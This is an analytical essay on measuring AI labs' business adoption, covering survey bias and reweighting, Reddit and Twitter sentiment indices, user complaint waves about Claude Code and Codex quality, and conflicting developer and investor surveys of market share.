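A trend can go wrong in this way even if everyone's chance of responding stays the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine two groups of equal size. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. If 20% of the first group are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%. When the first group reaches 80%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The bias has grown from 3 percentage points to 12. Both rates have quadrupled, however, so the survey gives the right percentage growth but the wrong change in percentage points.

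The survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate was poor on 27 March 2021. By early May, when the states' rates had moved further apart, its ranking agreed well with the official one, even though ρ had risen. But the survey asked the same question in every state. A ranking of labs involves a different ρ for each lab, since the firms overrepresented in a panel may like one lab and be indifferent to another.

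A changing mix of users can distort results more than a fixed bias. Suppose a third of all firms are technology firms. Lab A sells to 60% of them and to 30% of other firms, while Lab B sells to 45% of both. If technology firms become a larger share of the panel during the year, Lab A will appear to gain on Lab B even though no firm has changed which labs it buys from.

| | All firms | Panel in January | Panel in June |
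|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| Buy from Lab A | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| Buy from Lab B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Lab A gains six points in the panel and overtakes Lab B, but among all firms it has gained nothing and is still five points behind.

In mid-September 2012, a Pew poll on the American presidential election had Barack Obama ahead of Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%. After their first debate in October, Pew had them tied at 46%. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, pointed out that the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, had risen from 32% to 37%. Either people were misremembering their old votes or different people were answering the poll.

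Pew had interviewed new people for each poll, so it couldn't tell whether voters had changed their minds or different kinds of people were responding. Gelman's team had been surveying Xbox users, many of them repeatedly, so it could compare the same people's answers before and after the debate. Democrats had become less willing to respond. According to Slate's *Don't Be Fooled by Clinton Trump Polling Bounces* (2016), fewer than 2% of the Xbox respondents changed their preference in the final month, and changes in who responded explained two-thirds of the apparent swings.

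### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting means counting some members of a sample more heavily so that the sample's make-up matches the population's. In the two-lab example, an analyst who knew that a third of all firms were technology firms could weight the panel to match. Lab A would then come out at 40% and Lab B at 45% in both months, and the false trend would disappear.

Reweighting works here because technology firms in the imagined panel buy the same way as those outside it. If 70% of the technology firms in the panel bought from Lab A, compared with 60% of all technology firms, the reweighted estimate would be 43% instead of 40%. Adjusting the mix of the two kinds of firm would not remove that difference.

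The Xbox survey's respondents were 93% male. Gelman and colleagues first adjusted for sex, age, race, education and state, but the result still showed the same false swing as the ordinary polls. After the debate, a larger share of respondents were Republicans, even among white male college graduates of the same age in the same state. Most of the swing vanished when the team also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote. This was safe because respondents had stated their party when they registered. If the team had used each day's answer, a real change of allegiance might have looked like a change in the sample.

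The Facebook vaccine survey also used weights, which cut the female share of the sample from 67% to 52%, close to the true 51%. But the weights did not include education, and 79% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 61% of adults. Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and was still off by more than ten points. In India, a telephone poll of about 2,700 people a week matched the census on age, sex, education and rural residence after weighting, yet it overstated vaccination by 14 points on average. A sample can match the population on every trait that has been checked and still differ from it on the trait the survey is trying to measure.

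Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how well weighting corrects errors in online surveys in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, a Pew Research Center study. They used more than 30,000 interviews from online panels that people had chosen to join, and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting and about 6 points after the best method they tried, so roughly 70% of the error remained.

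The choice of characteristics mattered more than the method. Adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, to the basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while more sophisticated methods never beat the simplest one by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

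Weighting can also increase the error. In Meng's formula, uneven weights enlarge the middle factor, so they help only if they reduce ρ by more than enough to offset that increase. For instance, if the standard deviation of the weights equals their average and the sample covers a small part of the population, the weights have to cut ρ by about 29% just to keep the error the same size.

Another approach is to estimate ρ from a past case where the true result is known and assume it hasn't changed. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tried this on a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 American election. The pollsters had chosen respondents to match the adult population, but the survey still understated Trump's vote. Its 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as a random sample of 19, hardly more than the 17 for Wyoming's 88 respondents. Part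 of the gap arose because the calculation included people who didn't vote. Correcting each state's estimate with the average ρ from 2016 reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5.

Chooi made the correction after the election, and it worked because the bias against Trump voters was similar in both years. An analyst of AI labs would need a true figure from which to measure the bias, and the bias would have to stay similar until the next estimate. Anthropic's accounts don't show what share of American firms pay it, so ρ for a business panel such as Ramp's remains a guess, and it may change whenever the panel adds a different kind of client.

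## Forum mentions and sentiment

Forum posts are easier to obtain than business records such as Ramp's because anyone can read and count them. A mention index counts how often people name each product, and a sentiment index also estimates which product they prefer. Which lab comes first can change with the forums, dates and keywords an analyst chooses, how software sorts the posts by opinion, and whether a post with 500 votes counts for more than a post with two.

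### Tweets and votes

The closest precedent is the attempt to forecast elections from Twitter, because those forecasts can be checked against an official count. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets from the weeks before the German federal election of September 2009, each naming one of the six parties in parliament or one of their leading politicians. Each party's share of mentions was within 1.65 percentage points of its share of the vote, on average, which was nearly as accurate as the final polls. This was surprising, because 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages.

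Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with their own collection of tweets. For the same six parties and dates, they got an even smaller average error of 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, which had a large online following and no seats in parliament. It received 34.8% of the mentions but 2.1% of the votes, and the average error rose to more than nine points.

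Hardly anyone expected the Pirates to win seats, but that expectation probably came partly from opinion polls, as Jungherr and colleagues pointed out. A tweet count that leaves the party out for that reason is therefore not an independent forecast. Small AI labs with devoted online followings pose the same problem. An analyst who excludes one because few businesses pay for its models is relying on the adoption data that the index was supposed to replace.

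The error also depended on the dates covered. Tumasjan's team had stopped counting eight days before the election and didn't explain why. The error rose to 2.13 points when Jungherr's team extended the count to election day, and to 3.34 when they used only the last three days of the original period.

In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) reviewed 14 attempts to predict elections and judged half successful. The researchers wrote up every attempt after the election, when they could still try different dates and parties. Six of the seven successes came from one team, which applied two methods to six American races and picked the winner half the time. Sitting members of Congress win about nine races in ten, so always picking the incumbent would normally do much better.

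Gayo-Avello also compared the vote-share forecasts with a baseline in which each party or candidate repeated the previous election's result. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Election | Repeating the last result | Counting tweets | Scoring sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| German federal, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
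| Irish general, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singaporean general, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Counting tweets beat the baseline in three of six elections. Scoring their sentiment beat it in three of four, but the Irish and Dutch versions also used opinion polls. Nearly a decade later, *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021) still reported that researchers often reached conflicting results.

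Most early sentiment scores came from counting positive and negative words. The method's pioneers knew that it misread many tweets, but they expected the errors to cancel out in a large sample. Gayo-Avello tested this on people who had announced their 2008 vote on Twitter. When the software labelled someone an Obama voter, it was right 88.8% of the time, but for McCain voters it was right only 17.7% of the time. If it labelled 700 people as Obama voters and 300 as McCain voters, then at those rates about 870 of the 1,000 would actually have voted for Obama, so the errors would not cancel out.

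### A Reddit dashboard for coding agents

In October 2025, a developer who posts as waprin published *Claude Code vs. Codex*, which presented a dashboard of Reddit opinion on the two programming tools. The dashboard searched for comments that compared them and used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to judge which tool each commenter preferred. It found that 65% of the comments favored Codex, or 79.9% when weighted by upvotes, but that Claude Code was discussed four times as much. An index based on mentions would therefore have ranked Claude Code far ahead, even though sentiment strongly favored Codex.

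Readers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, soon found problems with the sample. One said it seemed to omit r/ClaudeAI, a much larger Reddit forum with many comparisons of the two tools. Another, who used both tools at work, wrote that most colleagues preferred Claude Code and that the company paid for it. This commenter thought many of the most vocal Twitter users were developers working alone on new projects. Such developers usually pay for their own tools, and price was the dashboard's most discussed theme. Employers may care less about a tool's monthly limit than about how well it fits their existing code.

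Even in the right forum, people who compare two tools are not typical users. Someone who has just switched from Claude Code to Codex has much more reason to write about Codex than someone content with Claude Code. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, a few months after Claude Code came out, so at first more people could switch from Claude Code to Codex than the other way.

Keyword matching also undercounts the product that a forum is about, because people often don't name it. Verum Research's *What 256 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Claude Code Community* (2026) counted product names in posts from r/ClaudeCode in May 2026. Codex had 34 mentions, Google's Gemini 16, the code editor Cursor 13, and Claude Code 8. Verum Research took the Codex count as a sign that users were thinking of switching. Some may have been, but Claude Code presumably came fourth in its own forum because members could write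 "it" or "Claude" instead. Verum Research also wrongly reported that Codex had more mentions than Gemini, Cursor and another tool, OpenCode, combined, when those three had 36.

A language model probably classifies Reddit comments much more accurately than a list of positive words does. For a fair comparison, its error rate still has to be similar for both products, and an analyst can check that only by reading a sample of comments about each. The result also depends on the categories available. One Hacker News commenter thought the tools so similar that choosing the wrong one was "at most a small mistake", which is hard to record as a preference for either. NoCode.tech's *Claude Code vs Codex vs Mistral Vibe* describes a later count of more than 10,000 Reddit comments, in which 57.4% of commenters thought Codex gave the best output for the money and 15.8% favoured Claude Code. The remaining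 27% or so were in a third group, and excluding them would have raised Codex's share to 78%.

The dashboard's two results also imply that a comment favouring Codex received, on average, about twice as many upvotes as one favouring Claude Code. Weighting by votes can be justified because far more people read a forum than write in it. However, one reader can upvote a hundred comments, and a comment posted early in a popular thread gets more votes than an equally good later one.

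### What happened to adoption

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025, and credited the growth partly to Claude Code. By October 2026, Anthropic was narrowly ahead of OpenAI in Ramp's count of American business customers. Anyone who had used the dashboard's 65% to forecast business adoption would have picked the wrong company. Claude Code was discussed more, which matched the outcome, but that may have been luck, since it had been around longer.

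Codex was growing quickly too. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs OpenAI Codex* lists more than 5 million weekly Codex users in mid-2026 and more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue for Claude Code. These figures can't rank the tools because users and revenue are different measures. Reddit posts may still have reflected a real move towards Codex among individual programmers, who have little effect on a count of businesses.

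The dashboard's two readings contradicted each other, so one of them was almost certain to look right afterwards. This case shows that forum preference and business adoption can point in different directions for a year. Showing that discussion volume is the better signal would take many such comparisons, with the analyst naming the signal, the target and the date in advance each time.

### Complaints that found real faults

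Forum users have a better record at the narrower task of noticing when a product has stopped working properly. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began accidentally sending some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and at its peak two days later it affected 16% of those requests. Negative posts surged on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. Two other bugs also appeared in late August, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

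Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. But complaints surged only after the routing error had existed for more than three weeks, when it began rising to about 20 times its earlier frequency.

These faults may also have affected the October dashboard. One Hacker News commenter had used Claude Code every day in the summer, stopped for a business trip in mid-August, and found it "unrecognizable" in September. Others complained about tighter usage limits. If many of the Reddit comments came from people reacting to a bad month, they were a poor basis for predicting the following year.

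A second wave of complaints came in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the tool's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so the tool forgot why it was doing things.
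- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. One test later showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first it struggled to tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the faults. It published its explanation on 23 April, nine days after *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

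The most careful complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* describes how Laurenzo analysed 234,760 of Claude Code's actions in 6,852 sessions and reported on 2 April that the tool had become worse in February. This is better evidence than many annoyed posts because it is based on recorded behaviour. However, the earliest change Anthropic acknowledged came in March, so Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully account for the decline Laurenzo reported.

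All three changes affected Claude Code and related products, but not customers who used the same models through the API. The users were right about their tool, but an outsider would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic's models had become less capable or to expect its sales to fall. Its revenue was growing rapidly at the time. Growth can even increase complaints, since a company that triples its customers while quality stays the same should expect about three times as many.

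There have been false alarms, too. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark called BridgeBench, claimed in a viral post that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly made worse (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). The model's accuracy had supposedly dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30 (Blockport, *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*). On the six tasks in both tests, the score had barely changed. The real faults in Claude Code probably made the false claim easier to believe.

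It is often hard to tell whether a complaint was a false alarm. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its tool was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several smaller problems but no conclusive large one. A user, johnzfitch, later traced one fault to a version that OpenAI had released on 1 October, a month before that report, and published the cause in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* on 8 January 2026. This fault may explain only a few of the complaints, but it shows that a company can investigate and still miss something.

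Nobody knows what share of complaint waves are false alarms, because companies tend to publish an explanation only when they find a fault. Some complaining also seems to be permanent. In Verum Research's sample from May 2026, weeks after Anthropic had fixed the three faults, declining performance was still the most common theme, with 7 posts out of 256.

### Fake praise and recycled numbers

During the September 2025 troubles, so many people on r/ClaudeCode announced that they had moved to Codex that one user asked whether anyone could switch without posting about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, read some of these posts and assumed they were fake, even though he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that "the trend here is real". Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* quotes his post about this at length. Altman suggested that the posts seemed fake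 partly because real people had started to write like chatbots, very active users tended to change their minds together, and platforms rewarded posts that attracted attention. He also said that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning they had arranged fake grassroots posts, but he named no company and offered no evidence in that post.

Altman had an obvious interest in saying Codex's growth was real, but unlike outsiders, he could check the posts against OpenAI's usage figures. Even genuine posts are weaker evidence when people influence one another. If one popular post about leaving Claude Code inspires 50 more, an index counts 51 opinions, although far fewer people may have reached that opinion independently.

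Companies have paid for forum posts before. In 2013, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung for paying people to praise its phones online and criticise those of its rival HTC. A Hacker News commenter described a subtler method, in which a company pays people who already like its product to review it honestly. Each review may be sincere, but together they make opinion on the forum look more favourable than it is.

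Language models have made fake comments cheaper to produce and harder to spot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, without users' consent. The accounts used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, and users credited them more than 100 times with changing someone's mind. The researchers reported in a draft paper that no user had raised the possibility that the comments were AI-generated, and the moderators found out when the researchers told them. Readers of a forum about AI tools may be more suspicious, but suspicious readers can also mistake human writing for a model's. In the discussion of the dashboard, one reader remarked that a comment sounded like a language model, while accepting that a person had written it.

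A small number of fake comments could distort a sentiment index. Suppose 500 real comments are evenly split between two tools. Adding 214 fake ones for one tool would raise its share to 65%, the same as Codex's share on the dashboard. That is about an eighth of the number the Zurich team posted. A small campaign that almost any company could afford could therefore produce a result of that size, though this isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the dashboard. Lazer and colleagues described this kind of manipulation as a red-team problem.

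An index can also mislead people without any fake comments, when others copy an old result and present it as new. Quantum Jump Club's *Claude Code vs Codex 2026* (2026) reported what more than 500 Reddit comments supposedly showed about opinion in March. Its percentages for Codex, with and without upvotes, and its ratio for the volume of discussion match those of the October dashboard. A fresh count five months later would be very unlikely to produce all three figures again. Later that March, an AI assistant repeated the percentages in Daniel Vaughan's *Reddit Sentiment Monitor* (2026) and attributed them to a survey of more than 500 developers. A reader who found all three pages might have thought that Codex's lead was stable, when it had probably been measured only once.

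### When people stop posting

The meaning of a forum count can also change when people take their questions elsewhere. Programmers used to ask many questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they could ask a chatbot instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of the release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time.

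This matters for the analyst firm RedMonk, which ranks programming languages by combining their use on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with discussion on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona's team found that discussion fell more for the most widely used languages. A popular language could therefore fall in the discussion ranking without losing any programmers, whereas an equal percentage fall for every language would leave the order unchanged. Counting every question ever asked would reduce this distortion, but it would also give heavy weight to the years before ChatGPT and make it harder for a new language to rise.

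Forums about AI tools could drift in the same way. A programmer who has trouble with Claude Code can ask Claude for help instead of posting on Reddit. If Anthropic improved Claude's answers, people might post fewer questions about Claude Code, and a mention index would show Claude Code falling behind a rival whose users still asked for help on forums.

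## Developer and buyer surveys

Forum counts miss people who use a tool but never post about it. Surveys can reach some of them, and can also cover what executives plan to buy for their companies next year. But the results depend on who is invited and what they are asked. Because of those choices, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each came first in different surveys in 2026, sometimes in the same month.

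### Who answers the developer surveys

The largest survey of programmers is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). It received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only about 14,000 people answered its questions on attitudes to AI. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Fewer people now need the site for simple questions, so the mix of frequent visitors is probably changing. The share of respondents who work for themselves rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in one year. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents have made it easier to work alone, which may be true, but a change in who answered could explain some of the rise.

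JetBrains, which sells software for programmers, takes more care with its sample. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers, surveyed in eight languages between May and July 2026. The company set a quota for each region based on how many developers work there, then reweighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. The last adjustment is meant to correct for overrepresentation of the company's own customers. According to JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), they may have been more likely to respond to the previous edition, and some bias may have remained after weighting.

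The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, used a much simpler method for *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026). It asked its subscribers, and nearly a thousand replied. It made most questions optional and offered a detailed report on AI tools in return, which presumably appealed most to people who already cared about AI tools.

These differences mattered in early 2026, when two of the surveys overlapped but ranked coding tools differently. In an earlier wave in January, JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 developers and found that 29% used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, at work and 18% used Claude Code. The Pragmatic Engineer's survey in January and February found that Claude Code was already the most widely used tool. Chance can't explain much of this disagreement, because the margin of error on each JetBrains figure would be less than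 one point.

Company size probably explains some of the differences between surveys. COR Summit, a site for developers who work with AI, reports that 75% of the newsletter's respondents at small startups used Claude Code, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees the most common choice was Copilot, used by 56%. Claude Code's ranking in a survey can therefore depend on what share of the respondents work at large companies.

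By the summer, JetBrains also had Claude Code in first place, with 39% to Copilot's 21%. The newsletter's readers had been a poor guide to what developers in general were using in January, but a good guide to what they would use in June. One success doesn't show that such a group is a reliable early indicator, since enthusiasts also take up plenty of tools that never spread.

### How the question decides the winner

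Even with a perfect sample, which company comes first can depend on the question asked. In its January wave, JetBrains asked the same developers several questions, and three different companies each came first on at least one. The table combines JetBrains' later summary with COR Summit's account of that wave.

| What JetBrains measured | First place | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of the coding tool | GitHub Copilot (Microsoft), 76% | Cursor 69%, Codex 27% |
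| Use the coding tool at work | GitHub Copilot (Microsoft), 29% | Claude Code 18%, Cursor 18%, Codex 3% |
| Use the chatbot for coding at work | ChatGPT (OpenAI), 28% | Gemini 8%, Claude 7% |
| Are satisfied with the coding tool | Claude Code (Anthropic), 91% | – |

The 91% satisfaction score covers only Claude Code's users, who are fewer than a fifth of developers. Many of them probably chose the tool themselves, whereas a programmer at a bank may use Copilot because the bank bought it. People who dislike a tool also tend to stop using it, which removes them from the next satisfaction score.

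Satisfaction correctly predicted that Claude Code's use would grow, and it more than doubled in the following months. Engineers' stated favorites were a less reliable guide to Cursor's use. According to COR Summit, the Pragmatic Engineer asked which tool engineers loved most, and 46% chose Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% Copilot. But in the JetBrains surveys, Cursor's use at work fell from 18% to 12% between January and the summer, a slightly larger proportional drop than Copilot's.

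Counting the developers who use a tool can also give a different result from counting those who use it most. In the summer survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 31% used it more than any other tool. The share using Codex at work was 16%, up from 3% in January. But developers who mainly use Codex seem to rely on it more heavily. JetBrains (2026) found that 42% of them produce over 80% of their code with agents, compared with 32% of those who mainly use Claude Code.

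These figures allow a rough comparison of heavy users. About 10% of all developers mainly use Claude Code and write most of their code with agents (32% of 31%). The share for Codex is at most about 7% (42% of 16%), and would be that high only if everyone who uses Codex used it as their main tool. Claude Code still leads, but its share could be as little as 1.5 times that of Codex, compared with almost 2.5 times when counting all users.

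According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were "neck and neck" on use, with Google's a distant third, and slightly more people wanted to keep using Anthropic's than OpenAI's. The leading coding agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, with 66%, and Microsoft's Copilot, with 59%. Copilot offers models from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking of tools doesn't show how the labs rank.

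Claude Code leads Copilot in both large surveys, but by very different margins. This may be partly because Stack Overflow's percentages appear to cover only people who use coding agents. JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers use them at least weekly, so restricting its figures in the same way would raise Claude Code to about 43% and Copilot to about 23%. That explains little of the difference between the surveys, and the rest must come from who answered and how each company worded the question.

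Changes in a survey's wording can also create an apparent trend. Stack Overflow reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the 87% includes 48% who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Someone who checks every line because they distrust AI could truthfully choose the first answer. Much of the rise probably comes from the answer options, and a lab could appear to gain or lose ground in a yearly survey for the same reason.

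### A tracker with a changing leader

Surveys of companies have the same problems and far fewer respondents. VentureBeat's monthly tracker of agent platforms, which put OpenAI first in August 2026, covers organisations with at least 100 employees. The August survey drew 221 responses, of which 169 qualified, and 83 of the qualifying respondents said they made the final decision on buying AI. Of the 162 who named a main platform, 53 chose OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic.

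OpenAI's lead over Google is 14 companies, or 8.6 percentage points. If the 162 were a random sample, the standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, would be

√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n) = √((0.327 + 0.241 − 0.086²)/162) ≈ 0.059

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two platforms' shares and n is the number of companies. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 11.5 points either way. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from a Google lead of 3 points to an OpenAI lead of 20.

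The margin of error on each platform's share is about 7 points. The margin on the gap between OpenAI and Google is wider because each company names one main platform, so a company that picks OpenAI instead of Google raises one share and lowers the other. With the same shares, VentureBeat would have needed to survey about 290 companies for that margin to be as small as the gap itself. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain, at 21.6 points with a margin of about 10.

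All of this assumes a random sample, but these respondents selected themselves. Marshall reports that Microsoft led in the wave covering April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. He says the leader changed as the sample changed, and calls the August figures a snapshot, not a trend.

The previous wave shows how much the sample can matter. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reported results in August 2026 from 107 companies, 70% of which had Microsoft's platform among their tools. In the wave that Marshall described a month later, the figure was 18% (31 of 168). OpenAI fell from 68% to 45% and Anthropic from 47% to 27%. Microsoft's share fell by 52 points, while chance would rarely move it by much more than 10 with random samples of these sizes. A real drop of that size would mean that about three-quarters of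 the companies using Microsoft's platform had stopped using it in a month, which is hard to believe. Either VentureBeat reached a very different set of companies, or something about the question changed. Marshall notes that the August sample leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

The numbers were even smaller early in the year. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's share rose from zero in January to 5.7% in February, and noted that this was four of 70 respondents. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 14%.

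Answers about future purchases were just as unstable. In Plumb's article, 43% of respondents were considering Anthropic's platform and 25% OpenAI's. In August, 121 companies named a platform they might adopt, add or switch to; 41 chose OpenAI and 36 chose Anthropic. Marshall still put Anthropic ahead on interest relative to existing customers, because 45 companies already used it, compared with 75 for OpenAI. That ratio gives some indication of how fast a platform might grow, but it favors platforms with fewer customers. A platform with 50 customers and 45 interested companies would rank above one with 100 customers and 80 interested companies, though the second would probably win more new customers.

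### Two investors, two leaders

The most quoted estimates of the labs' business market share come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic. Dataconomy reports that Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined another. Menlo Ventures (2025) marked Anthropic's name with an asterisk. In November 2026, the firm's website carried a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners".

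Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the latest of its annual reports on business spending, puts Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had found OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of companies' spending on models. It also found that 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production, meaning in systems they relied on, compared with 44% for Anthropic. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI.

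So each investor's survey put its own company first. The choice of market can explain much of this without either firm having altered an answer. Menlo's mid-2025 estimate covered larger American companies and successful AI startups but excluded products for end users, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Claude Code did best among startups in the Pragmatic Engineer's survey, and OpenAI's strongest product, ChatGPT, is for end users. The a16z survey polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which left out startups.

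Reported revenue supports Menlo's ranking. Anthropic took in about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, based on a leaked figure for OpenAI, and Menlo's shares of API spending imply a ratio of almost 1.8. The close match is partly luck, because OpenAI's revenue includes subscriptions from nearly 100 million people, which aren't API spending, and the two companies record sales through cloud providers differently. Menlo published its report on 3 November, eight days after Anthropic filed its accounts. Agreement with figures that were already public is weak evidence that the survey could have identified the leader without them.

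Menlo's 2025 estimate is a fairer test, since Anthropic had published no accounts at the time. BigDATAwire (2025) carried the announcement that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, by 32% to 25%, based on a survey of 150 technical leaders. Those shares measured usage, whereas the later reports measure spending. If each of the 150 had named one lab, the margin of error on the seven-point gap would have been about 12 points. Anthropic's later revenue is consistent with Menlo's ranking, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic was already ahead in the summer of 2025, because neither company had published revenue for business API use alone.

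The executives in the a16z survey also predicted how spending would divide in 2026, on average giving 53% to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google. No public figure shows what those companies then spent. But by the second quarter Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI in total, including consumer subscriptions, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI taking about three times Anthropic's share among large corporate buyers. The executives seem to have badly underestimated how much they and their peers would soon be paying Anthropic.

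A third survey helps explain how OpenAI could lead one ranking and trail in another. In March 2026, Enterprise Technology Research asked about 500 respondents which models their companies used and planned to keep using. SaaStr, a software business publication, gives the results as 56% for OpenAI, 48% for Claude and 40% for Gemini. The survey counted companies, so Anthropic could trail in it and still lead on spending if its customers spent more on average.

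Google's results in the two surveys moved in opposite directions. Gemini rose from 27% to 40% of companies in a year, while Google's share of API spending in Menlo's estimates fell from 21% to 9%. These results are compatible. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI was 5.4 times the previous year's level. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled despite its smaller share.

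Menlo's totals also call for some caution because they changed between editions. Aigazine reported that the December 2025 edition put business spending at $37 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for 2024. The 2026 report gives $33 billion and $8.5 billion for the same years. Menlo may have narrowed the definition, since it now calls the quantity "deployment" spending, but combining the old and new figures would give the wrong growth rate.

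### Reasons, plans and purchases through the cloud

Despite their faults, surveys can cover business that other signals miss. Marshall notes that large companies often buy access to models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Those purchases don't pass through a routing service such as OpenRouter, but survey respondents can report them. The a16z survey counted a company as using OpenAI's models whether it got them directly or through a cloud provider. Including cloud purchases matters for Anthropic, which gets nearly half its revenue from them.

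Surveys can also show what happens inside a company when it changes models. In VentureBeat's October survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the software around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of those swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% took more than a month. In 45% of cases, performance dropped and the company had to rework its software, or it went back to the old model. When a company went back, traffic data might record both moves, but an analyst who saw only the first would wrongly count the company as a lasting customer of the new model.

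A company might keep using a model after a better one comes out partly because switching is a lot of work. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around how one model behaves, and Ben Kus, the technology chief of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that "a new model just maybe acts differently". Continued use therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer thinks the old model is best.

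Respondents' reasons for their choices need to be read as carefully as their preferences. In Plumb's article, only about one respondent in ten chose a platform mainly because it fitted a leading model, while 29% put flexibility first and 17% security. In Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), 42% of organisations cited performance as a motive for moving to a new model. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that good models became much less important. VentureBeat's answers add up to 100%, so each person apparently gave one main reason, whereas Menlo's top four add up to 173%, so people could give several. Choosing an agent platform is also a different decision from choosing a model.

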